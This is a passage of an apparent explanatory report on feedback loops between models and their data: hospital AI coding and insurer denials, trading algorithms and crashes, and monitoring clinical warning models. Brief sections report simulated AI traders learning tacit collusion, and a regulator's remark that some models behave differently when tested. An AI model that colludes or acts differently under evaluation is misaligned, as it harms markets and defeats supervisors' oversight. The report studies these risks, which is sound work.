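| B buys the software | $1.05 million | $1.05 million | $2.10 million |
| The insurer cuts again | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $2.00 million |

Everyone ends up with the same money as before, minus the cost of the software, but the records now describe a sicker population. Hospital B had little choice, because it was losing money while it did nothing. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, an American organisation that evaluates health technology, warns that insurers' cuts may most harm providers without these tools, which tend to be smaller, rural or independent.

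The conflict between hospitals and insurers is an escalation, a reinforcing loop in which each side's defence gives the other a reason to do more. When hospitals bill for more diagnoses, insurers' costs rise, so insurers cut or deny more payments. This reduces hospitals' income, so they search harder for billable diagnoses. In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, Cheryl Ericson, a specialist in hospital documentation, calls the cycle of denials and appeals a "negative feedback loop", using "negative" to mean harmful rather than balancing.

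Audits probably create a balancing loop too, since a hospital that expects one may stop billing for doubtful diagnoses. Nobody seems to have measured which loop is stronger.

Each side says the other started the arms race. Insurers say they are reacting to aggressive billing, while hospital executives in Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘AI arms race’ reshaping healthcare* say that insurers were among the first to adopt AI and that providers are catching up. Each side could be describing its own part of the loop accurately while overlooking how it keeps the loop going, as General Electric's managers did.

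### The Blue Cross estimate

The best-known estimate of how much hospitals' billing adds to insurers' costs comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover over 100 million people. In September 2026 it estimated that more complex billing had added $942 million to its members' costs. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that the analysis compared claims for hospital stays in 2024 and 2025 with those in 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million, or about 70 percent. Spread over 100 million people and two years, the total is a little under $5 per person per year.

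The association's main example is major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage in patients having this surgery rose by 55 percent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33 percent. Diagnoses of anaemia also rose, but blood transfusions, a common treatment for it, did not. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the association, concluded that AI was finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients". But according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), he also told CNBC that several factors contribute to the rise.

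Wennberg and colleagues' report, which the association published in March 2026, gives more detail about an earlier estimate. They calculated what hospital stays would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–23 level, and treated the difference as the cost of more intensive coding. Suppose a complex stay costs the insurer $15,000 and a simple one $10,000. If the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50 to 60 percent, the calculated extra cost is $500,000, even if the patients in the 100 additional complex stays really were sicker. If the September estimate used the same method, the $942 million is the cost of everything that made recorded cases more complex, and AI's share could be much smaller.

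To find out whether the patients were sicker, the researchers compared hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth had grown by at least 30 percent with other hospitals.

| Share of maternity stays (percent) | Early 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnosis, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Anaemia diagnosis, other hospitals | 7.9 | 8.2 |
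| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The transfusion rate at the fast-growing hospitals rose by half, though Wennberg and colleagues call it relatively flat. Anaemia diagnoses rose by 83 per 1,000 births and transfusions by only four, so heavier bleeding is unlikely to explain most of the increase in diagnoses. These hospitals also started with half the anaemia rate of the others, and catching up could account for only about half of their increase.

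One Blue Cross insurer audited patients' charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with an anaemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for anaemia. This is the strongest evidence of over-coding, because the auditors checked the diagnosis itself. But the insurer used its own obstetrician and chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, so the result can't be applied to hospitals in general.

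The evidence for a link to AI is weaker than the evidence for a link to coding, because the researchers grouped hospitals by how fast their diagnoses grew, not by whether they used AI. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives one direct comparison. A hospital's complexity rating rose by 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at others in the same state, but one hospital is too few to rule out a coincidence. Hospitals were already billing for more severe cases well before these tools were common. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* cites a federal finding that the number of Medicare stays billed at the highest severity level rose by almost 20 percent between 2014 and 2019, while the average length of those stays fell.

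### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association says the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the tools' effects on quality, access or spending. It says patients are older and have more complex conditions, and that AI helps hospitals record those conditions properly. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, which leaves hospitals with the sicker patients, and that coding rules have changed. It also accuses insurers of cutting payments automatically without reading the medical records, and says they often reverse those cuts on appeal.

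These explanations are reasonable for hospitals as a whole but work less well for maternity wards. Births have not moved to outpatient clinics in large numbers, and an ageing population would not triple the rate of anaemia at some hospitals in three years while leaving it almost unchanged at others.

The American Hospital Association cites a rise of about 5 percent in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals calculate that index from the same diagnosis-related groups that determine payment, so it would also rise if hospitals recorded more about the same patients.

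In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), vendors argue that the billing system is at fault and that their tools correct years of under-documentation, which would mean the old bills were too low. Ericson objects to using transfusion as the test because doctors first treat heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and drugs that contract the womb, and because the official guidelines let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis that required only evaluation or extra monitoring. But Ericson accepts that some hospitals probably over-report anaemia. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross association concedes that some of the increase may be correct coding but says over-coding is more likely.

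This can't be settled from claims, because they list diagnoses and treatments but generally not the test results or notes behind them, as the anaemia example shows.

| What changed | Anaemia codes | Transfusions | Blood test results | Do the extra cases meet clinical criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More women bled heavily | Rise | Rise | Worse | Yes |
| Hospitals recorded mild cases they used to leave out | Rise | Little change | Little change | Yes |
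| Hospitals recorded anaemia that wasn't there | Rise | Little change | Little change | No |

An insurer with only claims can see just the first two columns of results. These help to distinguish sicker patients from the other two explanations, but they can't distinguish better records from false ones. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some of them raise the payment without making any difference to the patient's care. An auditor would approve those diagnoses, and the insurer would still pay more for the same treatment.

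Insurers pay less if people accept that hospitals over-code, hospitals earn more if people accept that patients are sicker, and vendors sell their tools partly on the extra revenue. Insurers' interests reverse in Medicare Advantage, a US government programme that pays private insurers to cover mostly older people and pays more for members with more recorded illness. The American Hospital Association cites a federal advisory commission's 2025 finding that over-coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

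### Evidence from outside the dispute

The Peterson Health Technology Institute held a workshop in January 2026 with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology firms, investors and federal agencies. The institute concluded in its report that providers' use of AI is raising billing and medical spending. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that AI scribes increase coding intensity. Their agreement is useful evidence because some of them have a reason to deny the increase, but it did not extend to whether the extra codes were wrong.

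The measured effects of AI scribes are smaller than the advertising suggests. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who did and did not adopt the tools at the University of California, San Francisco. Adopters saw 0.8 more patients a week, or 2.8 percent more, according to UCSF, and Advisory Board puts their extra revenue at roughly $3,000 a year. The Peterson institute cites a report on one vendor's product in which revenue rose by $1,004 a month per provider, about four times as much. The San Francisco adopters chose to use the tool early, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Holmgren says it is still unclear how much of the gain came from extra care and how much from coding.

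Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that all six large health systems it studied billed a growing share of clinic visits at higher levels. Complex visits had been increasing nationally for a decade, so the rise among adopters may partly reflect that older trend. Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* notes that the rise may also reflect more accurate records. A nationwide study led by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health aims to answer some of these open questions.

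There is less evidence about the insurers' software. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that many insurers don't document their models' accuracy or test them for bias. At one San Francisco health system, insurers denied the same proportion of claims from doctors with and without AI scribes, so the scribes' notes apparently met the insurers' standards. This is evidence that insurers there didn't react strongly to the scribes, but it doesn't rule out payment cuts for all doctors.

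Most denials of prior authorisation are never appealed, so nobody learns whether they were correct. The Peterson institute reports that insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, providers and patients appeal 12 percent of denials and win 82 percent of those appeals. At these rates, 1,000 requests produce 100 denials and 12 appeals, of which about ten succeed. An insurer that trained its software on final decisions would treat the 88 unappealed denials as correct. Lenders have the same selective-labels problem with rejected applicants. The 82 percent figure probably overstates the error rate among those 88, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

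AI could make it cheap enough to appeal many more denials, but it also makes disputes cheap to prolong. The Peterson institute estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If AI halved the cost of a round but turned one round into three, the total would rise by half. Workshop participants described "bot wars" of automated messages. The institute has so far found no evidence that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the cost of the software is included.

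Settling disagreements earlier may weaken the loop. The company Optum reported 68 percent fewer denials for missing information and 88 percent fewer appeals in a pilot of its prior-authorisation tool at the Cleveland Clinic. However, Optum was assessing its own product, and missing paperwork is much easier to fix than a disagreement about whether a patient needs treatment.

### Codes and notes as future data

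The effects of this contest outlast the payments, because hospitals and researchers reuse the records. This can create a feature loop, in which the recorded diagnoses change although the patients haven't. At the hospitals where anaemia diagnoses grew fastest, there was one transfusion for every five diagnoses in 2022 and about one for every ten in 2025. A model that learned from the earlier records to treat the diagnosis as a sign of serious bleeding would overestimate the danger to many of the newly diagnosed women. A model retrained on the later records would give the diagnosis less weight, and might underestimate the danger to a woman who was bleeding heavily.

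Coding software can also distort hospital quality scores. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients die, as many as a formula predicts from the patients' recorded illnesses. If the software adds enough diagnoses to raise the prediction to 25, the hospital appears to have 20 percent fewer deaths than expected, although the number of deaths has not changed.

Payment formulas can pass the distortion on to other hospitals. In the earlier example, 500 complex stays cost $15,000 each. If hospitals move 100 simple stays that cost $10,000 each into the same tier, the tier's average cost falls to about $14,170. Insurers that later reset the price to match would underpay a hospital whose complex patients were all seriously ill. The Peterson institute's participants generally supported lowering prices in response to AI. This would control spending, but it risks underpaying such hospitals unless insurers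 can tell which hospitals' patients have really changed.

AI-written notes can overstate certainty or leave out information. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026) describes a University of California, Irvine, study of 62,811 pairs of draft and edited note sections. Doctors added words of doubt more often than they removed them, so the drafts tended to sound too certain. That matters for billing because clinics are not allowed to code a diagnosis that is only probable. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers reviewed 356 notes and found that accidental omissions were the most common error, at 18 percent. A disease could therefore seem to become more or less common after a hospital adopts a scribe, depending on which error occurs more often.

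Doctors corrected some of these drafts before they entered the record. If doctors come to trust the scribe and edit less, more of its errors will reach later models, including language models trained on medical notes. No study appears to have trained one version of a clinical model on records from before a hospital adopted AI coding and another on records from after, then tested both against blood results or chart reviews. Hospitals could make that comparison much easier by recording which diagnoses the software suggested and whether a doctor had already written them down. The Peterson institute's report lists mandatory disclosure of AI's role in coding as a way for insurers and regulators to spot inflated bills. This information would also help developers decide which diagnoses to trust.

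## Trading models and the prices they move

A trading model uses recent prices to decide whether to buy or sell. Its orders move the price, which is the next input for that model and for every other model that uses prices from the same market. This feedback loop can close in a fraction of a second because the price is both an input to the model and what it predicts. The hospital and lending loops usually close only after a model is retrained, which can take months or years.

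The feedback loop is reinforcing when traders sell as prices fall and balancing when they buy. Most markets contain both kinds of trader, so the size of a fall depends on which kind is stronger at that moment.

### A fire sale with one shared rule

In a fire sale, investors sell in a hurry, which lowers the price and forces others to sell. Suppose several funds own the same stock, and each sells a million shares for every 1 percent fall in the price. Every 10 million shares sold lowers the price by 1 percent. Bad news about the company then lowers the price by 4 percent. All percentages here are shares of the starting price.

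| Funds using the rule | Fall from the news | First round of selling | Second round | Third round | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No limit until the funds run out of shares |

The arithmetic is the same as for the two hospitals. Each fund adds 0.1 to the slope, and the total fall is 4/(1 − slope). A fund that tested the rule alone would find it harmless, because its selling adds only 0.4 points to the fall. With eight funds, the slope is 0.8 and the stock falls 20 points, 4 because of the news and 16 because of the rule. Each manager would probably still conclude that the rule had worked, since it got the fund out of a collapsing stock. If the funds then refitted their risk models to that week's prices, the models would estimate a higher risk and might trigger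 even faster selling next time.

The slope also depends on the buyers. If half of them withdraw, 5 million shares are enough to move the price by 1 percent, and five funds produce the same slope that ten did before.

Leveraged exchange-traded funds follow rules like this without needing AI. Such a fund promises investors a multiple of a stock's daily return. With $100 of investors' money, a fund that promises double the return holds $200 of stock. If the stock falls by 10 percent, the fund has $180 of stock and $80 of investors' money, so it must sell $20 of stock to hold twice its investors' money again. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, cites recent trading in South Korea as evidence that this kind of selling can amplify a fall.

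People who follow similar strategies can have the same effect. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by £19 billion, or 21 percent. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), hedge funds' retreat from such positions amplified the rise in bond yields in some markets, including the UK.

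### Option formulas and the crash of 1987

A model can also change prices when traders believe it and act on it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the best-known case in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. At first, market prices often differed from the formula's. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, and traders used them on the exchange floor to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive. They bought the cheap ones and sold the expensive ones, which pushed market prices towards the formula's, and by the mid-1980s the two were close.

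MacKenzie calls this Barnesian performativity, in which using a model makes the world more like the model. Prices could also have moved closer to the model because the new market matured, as trading costs fell and traders gained experience. In that case, prices would have moved towards any reasonably good formula, whether or not traders used it.

The same theory produced portfolio insurance. A pension fund that wanted to limit its losses could imitate an option by selling stock-index futures (contracts that track the whole market) as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. The calculation assumed that prices would move without large jumps and that the fund's own trades wouldn't affect them. Both assumptions are reasonable for one small fund.

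On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 percent. The official inquiry, the Brady report (1988), estimated that portfolio insurers managed $60 to $90 billion of shares. The market had already fallen by about 10 percent over the previous three trading days. Under their models, the insurers should have responded by selling at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, over 40 percent of the day's futures volume excluding the exchange's own floor traders. Other institutions guessed that these sales were coming and sold first, so the forecast that the insurers would drive prices down was partly self-fulfilling.

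The report blamed portfolio insurance only partly, and traced the start of the decline to a poor trade figure and a proposed tax on takeovers. Richard Roll went further in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988). He pointed out that all 23 major stock markets fell that month, though most of those countries had little or no portfolio insurance, and that the American decline was among the smaller ones in local currency. Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash and found that they were reacting mainly to the fall in prices, so many people were in effect following the same rule as the insurers' programs.

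In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland offered an explanation of how small sales could cause a large crash. Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance, so he had an interest in the answer. In their model, other investors can't tell automatic selling from selling by someone with bad news. They take the lower price as a sign of bad news and hold back from buying, so a modest amount of selling pushes the price down much further. If the funds had announced their sales in advance, the effect would have been much smaller.

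Since the 1987 crash, options that pay out in a crash have cost more than the original Black-Scholes formula implies. Traders' use of the formula had earlier helped bring prices into line with it, but portfolio insurance, a product based on the formula, probably helped end that fit. MacKenzie uses the term counterperformativity for cases like this, in which using a model makes the world less like the model.

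### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A mutual fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a day when investors were already nervous about Greek debt. According to a joint staff report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (2010), the program was set to target sales equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

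Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The extra volume looked like demand, so the program sold faster, an example of the feature loop described earlier.

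Orders to buy these futures shrank to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. Then the exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The trouble had already spread to individual shares, where many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading after the sudden price moves. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny.

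The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on one seller, replying that the program accounted for less than 9 percent of volume during the sell-off and did more than half of its selling while prices were recovering. The report's figures support the second point, since the program had sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts before the pause. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader not mentioned in the 2010 report, with spoofing, the practice of placing large orders with the intention of canceling them. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing.

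In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded during the crash much as they had on the days before. They didn't trigger the crash, but their normal trading didn't support the falling market. Regulators needed nearly five months with detailed trading records to produce an explanation, which people still dispute. An incident involving programs that change as they learn would be harder to reconstruct.

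### Experiments with AI traders

The programs of 1987 and 2010 followed fixed rules. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) simulates traders that instead learn by trial and error. Each trader has useful information about an asset's value and chooses how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading reveals the information in the price, which reduces everyone's profit. The traders can't communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less heavily and earned more than they would have under competition.

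The algorithms learned to avoid heavy trading in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned something like a threat. If a price move suggested that a rival had traded heavily, the others did the same, which wiped out the rival's gain. When random trading made results noisy, a flaw in how they learned made them cautious. An algorithm that lost money on a heavy trade through bad luck would rate that choice lower and rarely try it again, so it had little chance to correct its mistake. A lender has the same problem because it can't see whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Since all the algorithms learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

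Both outcomes made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. This danger differs from a fire sale because the traders traded too little rather than too much. The simulated market is also very simple, whereas real firms use many kinds of algorithm and change them often.

Evidence on language models is more reassuring about herding, where traders follow others against their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what others have done, and decides whether to trade. The language models relied on their own hints more than the professionals had, and herded less. The researchers could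 still make them herd by telling them to maximise profit in a setting where following the crowd was profitable.

*LLM Trading* (2025), by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues, describes a second experiment with a similar result. Language models traded in a type of market that reliably produces bubbles when people trade in it. The models kept prices near the asset's true value, and bubbles were small, but their strategies varied less than people's do.

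That lack of variety matters because traders can move together without copying each other, as the funds do in the fire-sale example. Hansen and Lee gave each model a separate hint, but funds that used one model to interpret the same news would in effect all have the same hint. Their result suggests that language models might cause fewer bubbles, but it doesn't show whether they would cause more fire sales.

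A model's instructions also affect how it trades. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated exchange where prompts told language models to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers (who stand ready to buy and sell). The models kept to these roles, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. If firms using the same model wrote their prompts independently, their trading might vary more than the shared model would suggest, but nobody outside the firms knows how similar their prompts are.

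Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand the agents' decisions in familiar terms. Prices would then become harder to interpret. The argument is theoretical, but it would extend the problem Gennotte and Leland described, because investors who don't know why others are selling are less likely to buy.

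### How the Bank of England's view has changed

The Bank of England has followed the question closely, mainly through its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. In a May 2024 speech, committee member Jonathan Hall worried that advanced trading algorithms could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated", as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports. Hall thought some algorithms could even learn to amplify shocks.

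The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) reported that firms were already using older AI techniques, such as decision trees, to refine predictions for fast automated trading, but that autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread. It added that if autonomous trading spread, firms might hold increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress. That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets for the time being, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

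A committee of MPs accused the Bank of England of taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter dated 1 April 2026. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes planned tests of whether AI agents would herd and deepen a sell-off. On 27 March, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that present systemic risk, but that the risk could grow quickly. It asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

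By June, Breeden (2026) was saying in *Agents of change* that the existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that a human could not realistically check everything an agent does. She still said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Seers (2026) reported the first two points as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules, after years in which the Bank had said its existing ones were enough.

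*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned in a speech on 11 November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The committee met eight days later and judged that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions still seemed limited. It also discussed self-reinforcing interactions between agents, and accepted that agents at different firms could each do what their owners intended and still destabilise the market together. Controls inside each firm can't rule that out, so the committee said someone would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards are adequate.

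The Bank's estimate of the danger has risen faster than the evidence for it. The two 2026 records describe real amplification but attribute it to leveraged funds and hedge funds, not to AI. The best figures on adoption come from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46 percent of firms that answered the full survey had agents that could act within set limits, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms across financial services, where one very large fund could matter more than fifty small lenders, and they don't measure how much trading the agents do.

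### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. Trading stops for the rest of the day at 20 percent. Exchanges introduced the first version after the 1987 crash, on the Brady report's recommendation. Circuit breakers are meant to create a balancing loop, in which a large fall triggers a halt, the halt gives buyers time to arrive, and their buying limits the fall.

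In the fire-sale example, suppose there are five funds and half the usual buyers have stepped back, so the price falls by 4 points in every round. After the news and one round of selling, the price is down 8 percent and trading is halted. If the missing buyers return during the halt, the slope drops to 0.5 and the price settles about 12 percent down. If they don't return, the halt only postpones the rest of the fall. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have worked because buyers came back.

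The main objection to circuit breakers is that traders can see a halt coming. Someone who fears being locked into a falling market will sell before the threshold, which makes reaching it more likely. If the five funds each sold 2 million shares instead of 1 million for every 1 percent fall, the slope would double even with all the buyers present. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues analyse this "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and find that a circuit breaker can increase volatility near the threshold. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, with a pause at 5 percent and closure for the day at 7 percent. It closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended it. The two thresholds were unusually close together, so the failure may have been due more to that design than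 to circuit breakers in general.

Halting one part of a market can also weaken another. In 2010, firms switched off their own systems to protect themselves, and together they removed the buyers that everyone else needed. Breeden suggests considering market-wide guardrails similar to circuit breakers, or "kill switches" for faulty AI models. A kill switch would help if it stopped the sellers, but it could make a fall in prices worse if the same models were also doing most of the buying.

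Brunnermeier proposes separating markets so that some keep working with people in charge, as a fallback if the agents fail. But separation would normally leave each market with fewer buyers, so a given sale would move its price further.

### What supervisory scenarios can establish

Supervisors can't cause a crash to see what AI traders would do, so they use scenarios. In the Bank's system-wide exercise of 2023 and 2024, about 50 firms said how they would respond to a severe shock, then answered again after learning the combined effect of their responses. Some funds were counting on loans that their banks did not intend to make. The exercise was valuable mainly because it exposed conflicts like this between firms' plans, which no firm could have found by testing itself.

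The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on Project Logos, which has language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden says the aim is to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Simulation suits this question because researchers can give the same shock to agents built on one model and to agents built on several, and any consistent difference must come from the design.

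Estimating how far prices would fall in a real market is much harder. In the fire-sale example, the fall depends on how many funds share the rule and how many buyers remain, and a simulation has to assume both. It also can't show how likely the shock is. In the older exercise, people at each firm described what they would do, but a firm may not be able to predict what its own AI agent would do in conditions the agent has never met. Running the agent in the scenario would give better evidence, though Breeden notes that some models behave differently when being tested.

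## Monitoring a model that changes its own test data

A hospital can check a warning model against real patient outcomes every day, but the model has already altered those outcomes. When an alert prompts treatment that works, the hospital's monitoring dashboard counts the alert as a false alarm because the predicted event didn't happen.

Suppose a model sends alerts for 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Without the model, 40 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors respond to the alerts with extra treatment, which prevents 20 of the 40 cases.

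| | Without the model's influence | On the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of alerts followed by deterioration) | 40 of 100, or 40% | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorations that the model flagged) | 40 of 60, or 67% | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 880 of 900, or 98% | 880 of 900, or 98% |

The dashboard would show the same figures if the alerts had prevented nothing and only 20 of the flagged patients had ever been in danger. The hospital should probably repair the model if that is what happened, but it should leave the model alone if the alerts did prevent harm.

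### Adding back the events that never happened

Ansari and colleagues measured this bias in a simulation of a million patients and 100 doctors. They held the model's accuracy constant and made the doctors respond more and more strongly to its alerts. When the chance of treatment had risen by 0.16, observed sensitivity was about 40 percent below its true value and observed precision about 65 percent below. With that much bias, a true precision of 40 percent would be measured as 14 percent. But the simulated treatment divided the odds of the event by about 22,000 for a patient with an average response, so most real treatments would probably cause less bias.

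Their correction estimates how many events the model prevented and adds them back to the flagged group. Let D be the event, A an alert, and CE(M) the model's causal effect, which is the event rate with the model minus the rate without it. CE(M) is negative when the model prevents events.

Corrected precision = P(D given A) − CE(M) / P(A)

Corrected sensitivity = 1 − P(D and no alert) / (P(D) − CE(M))

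In the example, the event rate is 4 percent with the model and would be 6 percent without it, so CE(M) is −0.02. Corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40 percent. Corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.02/0.06, or 67 percent.

The hospital never observes the 6 percent, so it has to estimate CE(M) from its treatment records. Suppose that before the launch doctors treated 40 of every 1,000 patients and lowered those patients' risk by an average of 25 percentage points, which prevented 10 events. After the launch they treat 100 of every 1,000 and lower their risk by an average of 30 points, which prevents 30 events. The model therefore accounts for 20 prevented events per 1,000 patients. This method is safer than comparing event rates before and after the launch, which would also credit the model with the effects of every other change in the hospital.

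### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is no unmeasured confounding, which means that the records contain everything that affects both whether doctors treat a patient and whether the patient deteriorates. But doctors notice things that nobody writes down, such as a patient's colour or breathing. If they mainly treat the patients who look worst, the treatment will seem less effective than it is.

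Suppose this hides 20 points of the treatment's benefit both before and after the launch. The hospital would then estimate that the model prevented 8 events per 1,000 patients when it actually prevented 20. The corrected precision would be 28 percent, which is closer to the misleading 20 percent than to the true 40 percent. No test on the records alone can rule out such an error.

In the simulation, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But nothing hidden from the model influenced both the simulated doctors' decisions and their patients' outcomes, so the simulation confirms the algebra without testing the main assumption.

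Ansari and colleagues show that, if the hidden bias is the same before and after launch, the error in precision grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. If an intensive care unit is always full, a model can't increase the number of transfers, so under that assumption the error should almost disappear. The error may be larger in practice, because the model still changes which patients get the beds, and the hidden bias could change with them.

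The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. If nurses check unflagged patients less often, some of those patients may deteriorate as a result, and the last row of the table will be unreliable. Finally, the formulas cover a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, so they don't directly apply to a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

### Withholding alerts from a random few

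A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by silencing a random share of alerts and recording what happens to the patients. In the example, about 40 percent of these patients would deteriorate, which is the model's true precision.

Measuring precision to within 10 percentage points requires silencing about 90 alerts. Around 36 of those patients would deteriorate, and the alerts would have saved about half of them. The hospital would have to repeat this for each new measurement.

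It takes many more patients to detect a small effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing whether predictions change outcomes by assigning the predictions at random and comparing the results. Their formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two groups' event rates and d is the difference between them. The same calculation works for shown and silenced alerts. If the rates are 20 and 40 percent, N is about 40. If they are 38 and 40 percent, N is about 4,600. A real study needs about twice as many for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, because at size N the expected result only just reaches statistical significance and the study would miss the effect about half the time.

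Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried their test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed items on its pages at random. An item's position affected clicks in the men's section, but the test detected the effect in only about half of the samples of 100,000. Some loops may be too weak to detect even with as many patients as a hospital could ethically include.

Hospitals can sometimes randomise the treatment instead of the alert. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, used a trial that randomly assigned 1,518 patients at Michigan Medicine to receive or not receive a follow-up phone call after discharge. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than its existing score. Pausing all the calls would also have answered the question, but the hospital would have had to send the callers home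 or reassign them.

Normally, a model's predictions of readmission without a call can be tested only on patients who weren't called. Chen and colleagues also used the patients who were called, weighting each according to their estimated risk without a call. This reduced the number of patients needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the newer model's advantage from over 1,000 to 200. Pooling the two groups without weights required about 500, but that method is biased and can lead to choosing the wrong model. These figures come from resampling a single trial, and the reduction depends on good estimates of each patient's risk.

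### Randomising wards or hospitals

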